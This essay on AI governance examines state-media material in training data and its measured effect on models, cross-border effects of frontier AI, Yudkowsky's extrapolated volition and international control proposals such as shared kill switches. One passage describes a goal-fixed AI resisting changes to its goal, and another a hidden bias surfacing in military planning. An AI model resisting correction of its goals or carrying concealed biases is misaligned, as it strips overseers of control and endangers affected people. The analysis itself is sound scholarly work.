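Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, for runs of five words that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, roughly 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Commercial models were evidently trained on such material too, since they could complete a distinctive state media phrase from its first half 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as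 often as they completed ordinary web phrases.

The researchers gave Llama 2 extra training on the material to test whether it changes a model's answers. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. This is the paper's best evidence of cause and effect, though documents concentrated at the end of training may affect a model more than the same documents scattered among billions of others.

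The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know the purpose of the comparison judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. In a final study of 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways.

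A defender of the Chinese government could say that the models are accurate, since people who write in Chinese may really think better of Beijing than people who write in English. The list experiments suggest that this is partly true. But the matching phrases come from official articles, and critics cannot publish an equal number of replies. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* notes that governments may influence models inadvertently by forbidding newspapers to criticise them. Now that governments know this can influence models, some may do it on purpose.

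The effect may be greatest for languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which catalogues 118 million state media articles, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. China has detained at least hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs since 2017. Even a well-meaning developer who collected every Uyghur page on the web could therefore take much of their material about Uyghur life from the government responsible for those detentions.

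### Including people without their governments

Democratic governments can also misstate their citizens' values. In surveys of American candidates for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that politicians of both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were. Denmark's elected parliament has not asked Danes what an AI constitution should contain either.

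Democracies make it easier to correct leaders who misjudge what citizens value. Broockman and Skovron could publish their finding, and a challenger could use it to win a seat, but nobody in Riyadh could safely run for office on the claim that the king misunderstands what Saudis value. Democracies have this advantage only as far as people use it, and a Danish minority that objects in every edition of a constitution but never gets a change is little better off than people who cannot safely object.

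A stronger reply is that leaving these populations out would wrong them twice. Their governments already deny them a say at home, and AI developers would then ignore them because of what their governments do. This is a good reason to include a Saudi student's values, but not to accept the Saudi government's account of them. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* argues that governments tend to hold a more fixed idea of national identity than researchers or civil society groups do, so datasets they sponsor are likely to harm people on the margins. It doesn't test this claim, though the reversal between Han and minority answers in China shows how such harm could happen even in a survey no official had written.

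Developers can survey citizens directly. China Leadership Monitor reports that scholars still run political surveys in China, although research has become more restricted under Xi. Fear probably has little effect on people's answers to many of the questions a model's developers need to ask, such as how to address a grandmother or whether to mention alcohol in a recipe. It affects answers to sensitive questions a lot, and a list experiment, which conceals each person's answer, yields only one rough percentage at a time. That is enough to check an official claim of 90 per cent support, but training a model on hundreds of political questions would take far more data.

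A government's statement can still be evidence, though the government has an interest in the answer. It is most useful on matters where neither officials nor citizens have a reason to hide the truth, such as the dates of public holidays. When a Uyghur speaker asks about Beijing's rule, a model can describe what the government claims and what exiled Uyghurs report, and add that nobody has been able to freely ask the people of Xinjiang what they think.

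## People outside the state when one state's AI affects everyone

Kenyans have no claim to a say in how a Danish chatbot answers Danish parents. Governments assume a much broader permission to put their own citizens first, and they do so in nearly everything. This is easiest to accept when the effects stay within the country. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 4.1 per cent. If an American AI system affected everyone but served only Americans' values, about 24 in every 25 people would live with the results of a choice they had no part in.

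### A chatbot and a frontier system

The Swiss model Apertus mainly affects the people who use it. A woman in Manila who never uses it has little reason to care about its charter. A frontier system, one of the most capable at the time, can affect her even if she never uses it. It might find a flaw in her bank's software, do her call-centre job for a tenth of her wage, or advise the finance ministry that sets her taxes.

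A chatbot's values show mostly in its answers, which a reader can disagree with. A frontier system's values would also affect what it does when nobody checks each step, such as whether it warns a foreign hospital about a flaw it finds while working for an American agency.

People in other countries may soon use a large state's chatbot. The US government's summary of its *AI Action Plan* lists two presidential orders of 23 July 2025, one to promote exports of American AI and one to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. If a firm adjusts a model to satisfy its federal customer and sells the same model in Nairobi, users there get the adjustment too.

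### Who has the computing power

Training a frontier system takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few states have them. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the same year that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Together the two countries have 21 per cent of the world's people. The shares of computing power are rough because Epoch AI's list covered only a minority of the world's total.

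Cruder measures also put the United States far ahead. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports well over 5,000 data centres in the United States and just over 400 in China. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's and 24 times Britain's. The European Union plans to invest €20 billion in public computing centres, about 5 per cent of the planned cost of Stargate, a single American project. Most other countries depend almost entirely on American companies for cloud computing.

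### What the two leading states want

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. A commentary for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the plan's approach to international partnerships "all sticks, few carrots".

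The US energy department leads the Genesis Mission, a national AI project for science. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Its fields are energy, discovery science and national security (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*). A better battery from the project could help people everywhere, and a better weapon could threaten them. The list of beneficiaries in an official plan is therefore a poor guide to who will be affected.

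*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to enforce it themselves.

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The Chinese government talks more than the American one about sharing the technology, but a state can want people elsewhere to benefit from its AI and still want to decide how they do.

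### Weaknesses in everyone's encryption

A woman in Nairobi who pays her rent by phone relies on much the same cryptography as a bank in New York. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not have these weaknesses.

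The companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Their statement does not mention telling any other government. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the United States briefed it, according to The Record. The companies are also withholding their exact discovery dates, so people in other countries cannot work out how long the US government knew before it warned the public on 2 December.

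There are good reasons for secrecy. The weaknesses had always existed, so criminals or hostile states could find them too, and a warning sent to nearly 200 governments would probably leak. A world referendum would also have revealed them. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two other attacks on cryptographic algorithms, noting that they did not affect any system in use.

But someone still had to decide who would hear first, and a government that learns of a flaw before others do can use it to spy on them. There is no evidence that the American government did so here, but its National Security Agency had earlier used a flaw in Microsoft Windows this way for more than five years. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used it in an attack that hit computers in some 150 countries. English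 hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, affecting British patients who had no vote on how long an American agency kept the flaw secret.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, who wanted AI companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world", as he said they had promised in the White House accord. He also called the safety, security and prosperity of the American people "our North Star". Serving Americans and serving the world usually both require fixing a flaw quickly. The two aims conflict when an early warning would protect a bank in Nairobi but deprive American spies of a source, and a government guided by that North Star would then put Americans first.

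Neither company is simply an arm of the state, and both might have acted much the same way if they had been trying to serve everybody. But the case shows that a few people in one country can already make decisions about AI that the security of people in every country depends on.

### Which conditions still hold

Arbitrary borders were easier to tolerate when the effects of a decision stayed inside them, no state could dictate to the rest, people had a way out, and mistakes could be undone. A small country's national chatbot largely meets these conditions. Some members of the Danish minority in northern Germany might use a Danish model, but they can stop. Denmark cannot make Germany adopt it, and the model's developers can retrain it next year to fix mistakes.

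A frontier system's effects aren't contained within one state, as the encryption case shows, and people outside that state can't exit from them. Kenya could ban an American system from its offices, but people elsewhere would still use it to look for flaws in software and to compete for Kenyans' jobs. Open models make it easier for a country to avoid depending on a supplier, and Chatham House thinks relying on foreign open models is significantly better than relying on closed ones. But running an open model at home doesn't protect anyone from the effects of a stronger system used abroad.

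Whether one state can dictate to others depends on how far ahead it is in AI. The United States cannot currently dictate to China, but it has much more power over countries that rent their computing from American companies, because refusing American terms would seriously harm them. So the condition that no state can dictate to others has already weakened for most states, and it would fail for all of them if one government achieved the unchallenged dominance that Trump described.

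Robert Goodin's defence of putting compatriots first assumed that people in other countries also had a state able to protect them. A Kenyan government that cannot find out whether its banks' encryption is safe cannot give its people that protection. The argument therefore still allows a state to put its own people first with the Danish model. With a frontier system, a state may still do so in choices such as which language to support first, but not in choices that expose foreigners to serious harm they can neither avoid nor undo.

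Being affected by another state's AI does not automatically give foreigners a vote in that state, because a treaty may protect them better, as it would against a nuclear test near the Mexican border.

### When a mistake becomes permanent

Some bad decisions about AI can be reversed: a ministry can stop using a frontier system that gives it poor advice. Others are harder to reverse. People can't unlearn a way to break a cipher, and a state that uses a lead in AI to disable its rivals may leave nobody able to challenge it.

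The AI itself could also make its developers' choices permanent. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that a self-modifying AI with a fixed goal would not let anyone tamper with that goal. Changing the goal from A to B would mean that less of A gets done, so an AI pursuing A has a reason to prevent the change. If the developers had left most of humanity out of the goal, they might be unable to add those people later.

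Reform then has to come before the arrangement becomes permanent. Suppose that each year there is a chance *r* that people reverse a decision and a chance *q* that it becomes permanent, and that both cannot happen in the same year. The chance that reform comes in time is:

P(reversed in time) = r / (r + q)

If *r* is 25 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent, people reverse the decision in time 96 per cent of the time. If *r* is 5 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, this falls to a third of the time. Foreigners are likely to face a low *r*, because they cannot vote out the government responsible and must wait for its citizens to object. Nobody knows what *q* is for a frontier system. Companies now retire and replace models every year, but a government that waits until *q* is clearly high may act too late.

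### Why Yudkowsky included everyone

Extrapolated volition is the limiting case, because a superintelligence that acted on it might shape everything that follows. Yudkowsky's proposal works roughly like this:

1. The AI models the minds of all living people in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together.
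3. It looks for wishes on which these improved people strongly agree. Where they do not converge, it leaves the options open.
4. It acts on the shared wishes, which may mean replacing itself with a different system that those people would prefer.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for starting from everyone. He thought the programmers were ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and he wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over whose values go into the AI.

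To explain this motive, Yudkowsky asked what advice people could give if he first deleted their names from it. A man called Dennis who wants to own the world couldn't advise "give it to Dennis", only "give it to whoever asks", which would be no use to him. Yudkowsky then imagined al-Qaeda programmers, careful enough to fear their own mistakes, asking what they would want an atheist American Jew to do if he were writing the AI instead. They would like him to include only Muslims, but they know he would never agree. The best advice he might follow is to include the whole world, and by the same reasoning they should follow it themselves.

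His other reason was to avoid irreversible steps. Programmers who start with all humans can let the improved majority decide later whether to add chimpanzees, for instance. If they start with only Americans, the other 96 per cent of humanity can join only if the Americans, with their wishes improved, would admit them.

Yudkowsky didn't think including everyone made the result safe. He worried that if 80 per cent of people were selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He allowed for a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but he thought programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the AI would be taking over the world.

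### A national base and the motive to fight

If the rule "use Americans' values" is restated without naming a country, it becomes "use the values of whichever nation builds the AI first". Few Americans would accept that rule if a Chinese laboratory were ahead.

Suppose two states are racing to build such a system. Each values the future at 100 if its own citizens' values go in, at 20 if the rival's go in, and at 80 if everyone's do. If the winner will use only its own citizens' values, raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth

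0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8

If both have credibly promised to include everyone, the same advantage is worth nothing, because the future is worth 80 whoever wins. They may still race for profit or military power, but they would no longer be racing over whose values count.

In an even race, the national rule gives each state an expected 60, so both should prefer to include everyone. A selfish state that is the clear favourite should prefer the national rule, which gives it an expected value of exactly 80 at a 75 per cent chance of winning and 92 at 90 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument about fighting therefore works well between near-equals but gives a confident leader only a moral reason to include everyone.

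A desperate rival might also start a war that leaves both it and the leader with nothing. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected 92 falls to about 74, and including everyone is again the better choice.

People outside the state also have to believe the promise to include everyone. A Chinese general would want proof that an American system gives his compatriots equal weight, but inspecting the system might reveal how to build one. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that Yudkowsky paid too little attention to the politics of the period before such a system exists. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether careful projects would have anything left to fight over. They might agree to include everyone and still disagree about how far to extrapolate people's wishes, since more reflection could favour one side.

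Basing the AI on one nation's wishes is also unnecessary if everyone's wishes would converge after reflection, and unfair to outsiders if they would not. The exception is when including everyone would take so long that a much worse project would win.

### Replies from defenders of national projects

Large states have always affected outsiders, and few people think the US Federal Reserve should let Mexicans vote on interest rates. This is a good reason not to demand a worldwide vote on every decision whose effects cross a border. But states have also signed treaties on sulphur and ozone-depleting gases, which limited what voters in any one country could decide. A mistake with a frontier AI system may also be impossible to correct, unlike a bad interest rate decision, which a central bank can revise two years later.

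Defenders can also argue that rival national projects check one another. If American and Chinese systems are about equally strong, neither government can impose its values on everyone, and other countries can bargain with both. A single system that served a global average might be more dangerous, because nothing could stop it if its designers had made a mistake. This is probably the best argument for national projects, but it supports having several of them, whereas the American government's stated aim is dominance that nobody can challenge. A balance between great powers also doesn't reliably protect other countries. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 even though the United States balanced its power.

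Nobody has the authority to write a global list of who counts either. The United Nations General Assembly gives each government one vote, and most people live under governments they cannot remove. A company that tried to survey humanity would have to choose the translators, questions and weights without anyone's permission. If everyone had equal weight, India and China would together have over a third of the total, and small peoples could become persistent minorities worldwide. Yudkowsky's method might reduce this problem, because a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent.

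Nobody has authorised a global list, which weakens any claim that it is democratic. But the other 96 per cent of the world's people have not authorised the American government either, so the list's weakness does not give that government authority over them. A list of all living people also needs no border, independence day or citizenship law, so it would avoid the disputes about Estonia's residents and Western Sahara's voters. It would still exclude some groups. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement, refers to "currently existing humans", which leaves out future generations and animals.

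Finally, citizens' values may already include concern for outsiders. There are about 23 foreigners for every American, so even a little concern for each of them adds up. Suppose each American would gain 10 units from a policy and each foreigner would lose 2. Foreigners would then lose about 46 units in total for every American who gains 10. If Americans count a foreigner's loss at a tenth of their own, the 46 counts as 4.6, which is less than their gain of 10, so they adopt the policy. If they count it at a quarter, it counts as 11.5, and they reject the policy.

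Concern for outsiders can therefore protect them, but only if it is fairly strong. This concern also reflects what Americans think is good for foreigners, who may disagree, and Americans can withdraw it. In 2025 the American government cancelled most of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and then closed the agency. Patients at African clinics that USAID had funded had no vote on the decision.

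## Ways to keep national membership while limiting what it decides

National electorates could keep their current members but decide fewer matters. Americans, for example, could still elect Congress without foreign voters but have no right to decide certain things about a frontier AI system. This is a middle position between leaving every decision to inherited electorates and giving a vote to everyone affected.

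Miller would sometimes change a decision's domain or scope rather than the electorate. He applies this to laws that make an act a crime wherever in the world it happens. Robert Goodin thinks such laws subject nearly everyone to foreign states and so strengthen the case for a worldwide vote. Miller answers that states should mostly stop making them and rely on agreements with each other to control cross-border crime. A government could similarly bar its national model from acting on computers abroad, and foreigners would then need no vote on such actions. But a state cannot keep every effect of its model within its borders. If the model finds a flaw in a cipher, the flaw matters wherever people use that cipher.

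### Consideration without a vote

Miller thinks a state usually owes affected outsiders due consideration of their interests but not a vote, just as a selection committee does with job candidates. He quotes the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, who wrote that a claim to just treatment "is quite different from being entitled to participate" in a group's decisions. Miller adds that some people should also have a chance to put their case directly, and a smaller number should have a vote.

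Fung and Gray object that a democracy based on states gives affected outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* adds that people abroad can experience a democratic decision as "oppression, domination, or tyranny", and that rules of membership cannot justify this. A rejected job candidate can often go to court if the hiring committee treated her unfairly, but a Kenyan who wants fair treatment from an American AI developer has no vote in America and little hope in its courts. A requirement to consider her interests does little for her unless somebody can check that it was met.

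Developers could make part of this limit testable. Citizens would still approve the principles used to train the model, but one principle would forbid it to help harm a foreigner in any way it would refuse to help harm a citizen. Testers could write 1,000 pairs of harmful requests, with each pair differing only in where the victim lives. If the model refused 96 per cent of the requests with a victim in Chicago and 81 per cent of those with a victim in Nairobi, the developers would have to retrain it and publish the new result.

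Such a test covers only the harms that testers think of. A tester in Ohio may not realise that many Kenyans keep their money in phone accounts, so a short outage can stop a family from buying food. Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that a guardian can stand in for people who cannot vote only if she knows their interests and cares enough to act on them. He thinks parents can do this for their children but nobody can do it for descendants 300 years from now, so the law has to protect those descendants instead. Kenyans are alive and can speak for themselves, so developers have little excuse for guessing at their interests.

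### What a national electorate may not decide

Consideration leaves every decision with the state, while a stricter approach takes some away, beginning with decisions that violate human rights. Goodin argues that democracy itself supports this limit, because any reason for counting votes is also a reason not to let a vote authorise torture or genocide. That reason applies whether the victims are inside or outside the state's borders. Goodin would ideally give everyone in the world a vote on everything, but a defender of national electorates can accept his limits without sharing that ideal.

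A minimum set of rights for everyone would forbid a state from using its AI model to jail foreign critics or shut down a foreign hospital. It would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI system, since the usual lists of rights do not include protection from competition.

Goodin also argues that today's electorate must not bind later ones, which have the same claim to make their own laws. If American voters in 2027 may not bind American voters in 2050, they can hardly have the authority to bind Kenyans in 2050. This would rule out, for example, a national decision to give a superintelligence goals that nobody could later change.

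States could ban such a step or decide on it together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe uses. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan for deciding together, in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short, given that governments needed two years to agree even on provisional rules for Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

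Those provisional rules included a promise to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Talks on permanent rules opened in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American share at 40 per cent. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could wait. A lead in AI might grow instead, and the leader would then have less reason to give up votes when the rules were renegotiated.

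The timing of a review matters too. Forethought suggests replacing the first rules for an international AI project within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or in 2045 if that is sooner. By AGI it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If the arrangement had a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent in each year after AGI, the chance of this happening before a review five years later would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, so a review before AGI would be much safer.

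### Pooling control among states

Miller thinks that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even if no electorate controls them directly. Some writers would go further and have states build the most powerful systems together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would divide its shares as follows:

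- **United States:** 52 per cent.
- **The other eight founders together:** 15 per cent.
- **All countries that agree not to train rival frontier models:** 10 per cent, half of it split equally between countries and half by population.
- **For sale to other countries and to companies:** 23 per cent.

Only countries may vote, and their shares determine their votes, so the United States could settle most questions alone. But major decisions, including the alignment target and the release of a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Under the draft treaty, the AI should also not be loyal to any single country.

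The two-thirds rule protects outsiders less than it seems to. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, so if they all agree, they need nobody else. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and only countries' shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 68 per cent. It would then need only to persuade five other founders. Kenya's free allocation would be about 0.06 per cent.

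The founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people, compared with 4 per cent for the United States alone. Forethought concedes that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but doubts that the United States would accept anything broader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas going from this coalition to all of humanity multiplies it by only about eleven. This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but a Kenyan could still complain that other people are deciding for her, which is true whether they number one or 760 million.

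Forethought also fears that a worldwide vote would favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. But 31 per cent is still a large share, and limiting what any electorate can decide is the better protection against such voters.

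In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes sharing ownership without a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, perhaps capping any one country's stake at 20 per cent. The host government would still regulate the company but would promise not to seize it. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't support it with great conviction.

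Bostrom argues that it would be less unequal than a project owned by one state. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a project that all Americans owned equally at 0.96. These figures measure share ownership, but control could be far more concentrated. Bostrom describes three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900, 90 and 10 shares in these classes respectively, the ten most powerful shares would earn 1 per cent of the profits and carry 85 per cent of the votes. He would prefer to spread votes widely, though he also suggests reserving the stronger classes for citizens of countries that accept a common AI framework, and giving the strongest to founders and other key parties.

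Bostrom's plan also changes who gets a vote, because people would vote in the company by buying shares with their savings rather than by being citizens. Foreign shareholders would still have no vote on the American laws that governed the company.

### From the classroom to the defence ministry

The same electorate can have wide authority over one use of a model and narrow authority over another. Suppose the Norwegian parliament pays for an AI tutor for 14-year-olds and decides how the tutor explains religion and how much it helps with homework. These choices hardly affect Swedes, so Norway owes them little beyond an honest account in history lessons of how the union between the two countries ended in 1905.

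The defence ministry then copies the model and asks it to plan military operations. Bostrom points out that a very capable system can help with planning and logistics even if nobody designed it for war. The model and the electorate have not changed, but the decisions now affect civilians in other countries. In Miller's terms, the scope has to shrink because the domain has grown.

| Decision | Tutoring | Military planning |
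|---|---|---|
| **Language and budget** | Norway decides | Norway decides |
| **Weight given to harm abroad** | Rarely matters | Norway may go above an international minimum but not below it |
| **Acting without human approval** | Norway decides, for example on marking homework | Norway may not allow it for attacks, which nobody can undo |
| **Review** | Every few years | Before each new kind of operation |

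A bias that did no harm in class can become deadly. Suppose the tutor's training also taught it to care more about Norwegians than about other people, and the ministry now asks it to choose between two plans. Plan A would probably kill 2 Norwegian soldiers and 40 foreign civilians, while Plan B would kill 5 soldiers and 4 civilians. If the model values a civilian's life at *w* times a soldier's, it prefers Plan A when

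2 + 40*w* < 5 + 4*w*, or *w* < 1/12

A model with *w* at one-twentieth would choose the plan that kills 36 more civilians to save three soldiers, and parents would not have noticed this bias when the model taught geometry. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage, but they don't set a number. So Norway and other states would have to agree on a minimum *w* and test the model against it before the ministry used the model.

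Some decisions affect every use of a model. If Norway published the tutor for schools everywhere, it would also publish the military planner, because both are the same model file. The stricter limits should therefore govern the model's release, even if parliament is thinking only of schools.

### Who enforces the limits

A written limit may not restrain a state that is far ahead in AI. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted model among the founding countries, so that nobody could run it without the consent of two-thirds of them. It would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. Bostrom describes a switch that no country could use alone. Each country regularly sends a signed message, and the machines stop if too few arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs.

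These devices would make cheating harder, but the host country controls the buildings and might find a way around the switches. Forethought leaves open whether any mechanism could restrain a member that had gained a decisive advantage. States can also keep their most dangerous work outside the shared project. Armed forces built their own satellite systems alongside Intelsat, and a defence ministry could likewise build its own AI.

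States would also judge their own uses of AI. Norway's defence ministry might describe a plan for an attack as logistics to avoid a review. An outside body could classify uses instead, but it would need access to military secrets. Forethought's plan has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the project's members would vote on whether another country was "in good standing". Only countries that passed would be promised that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A floor of human rights cannot depend on such a vote, because people keep their rights even if their government has trained a forbidden model.

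Pooled projects still mostly count people through their governments. Under Forethought's plan, a country with more people gets more shares, but its government casts the votes. The Saudi king would gain voting power from every Saudi, including the teacher his courts imprisoned for posts on X. Bostrom's shares would let people with savings bypass their governments. He suggests that charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest and let those people vote on how to use the shares. A charity that did this for Kenyans would first need a list of Kenyans, which it could get most easily from the Kenyan government.
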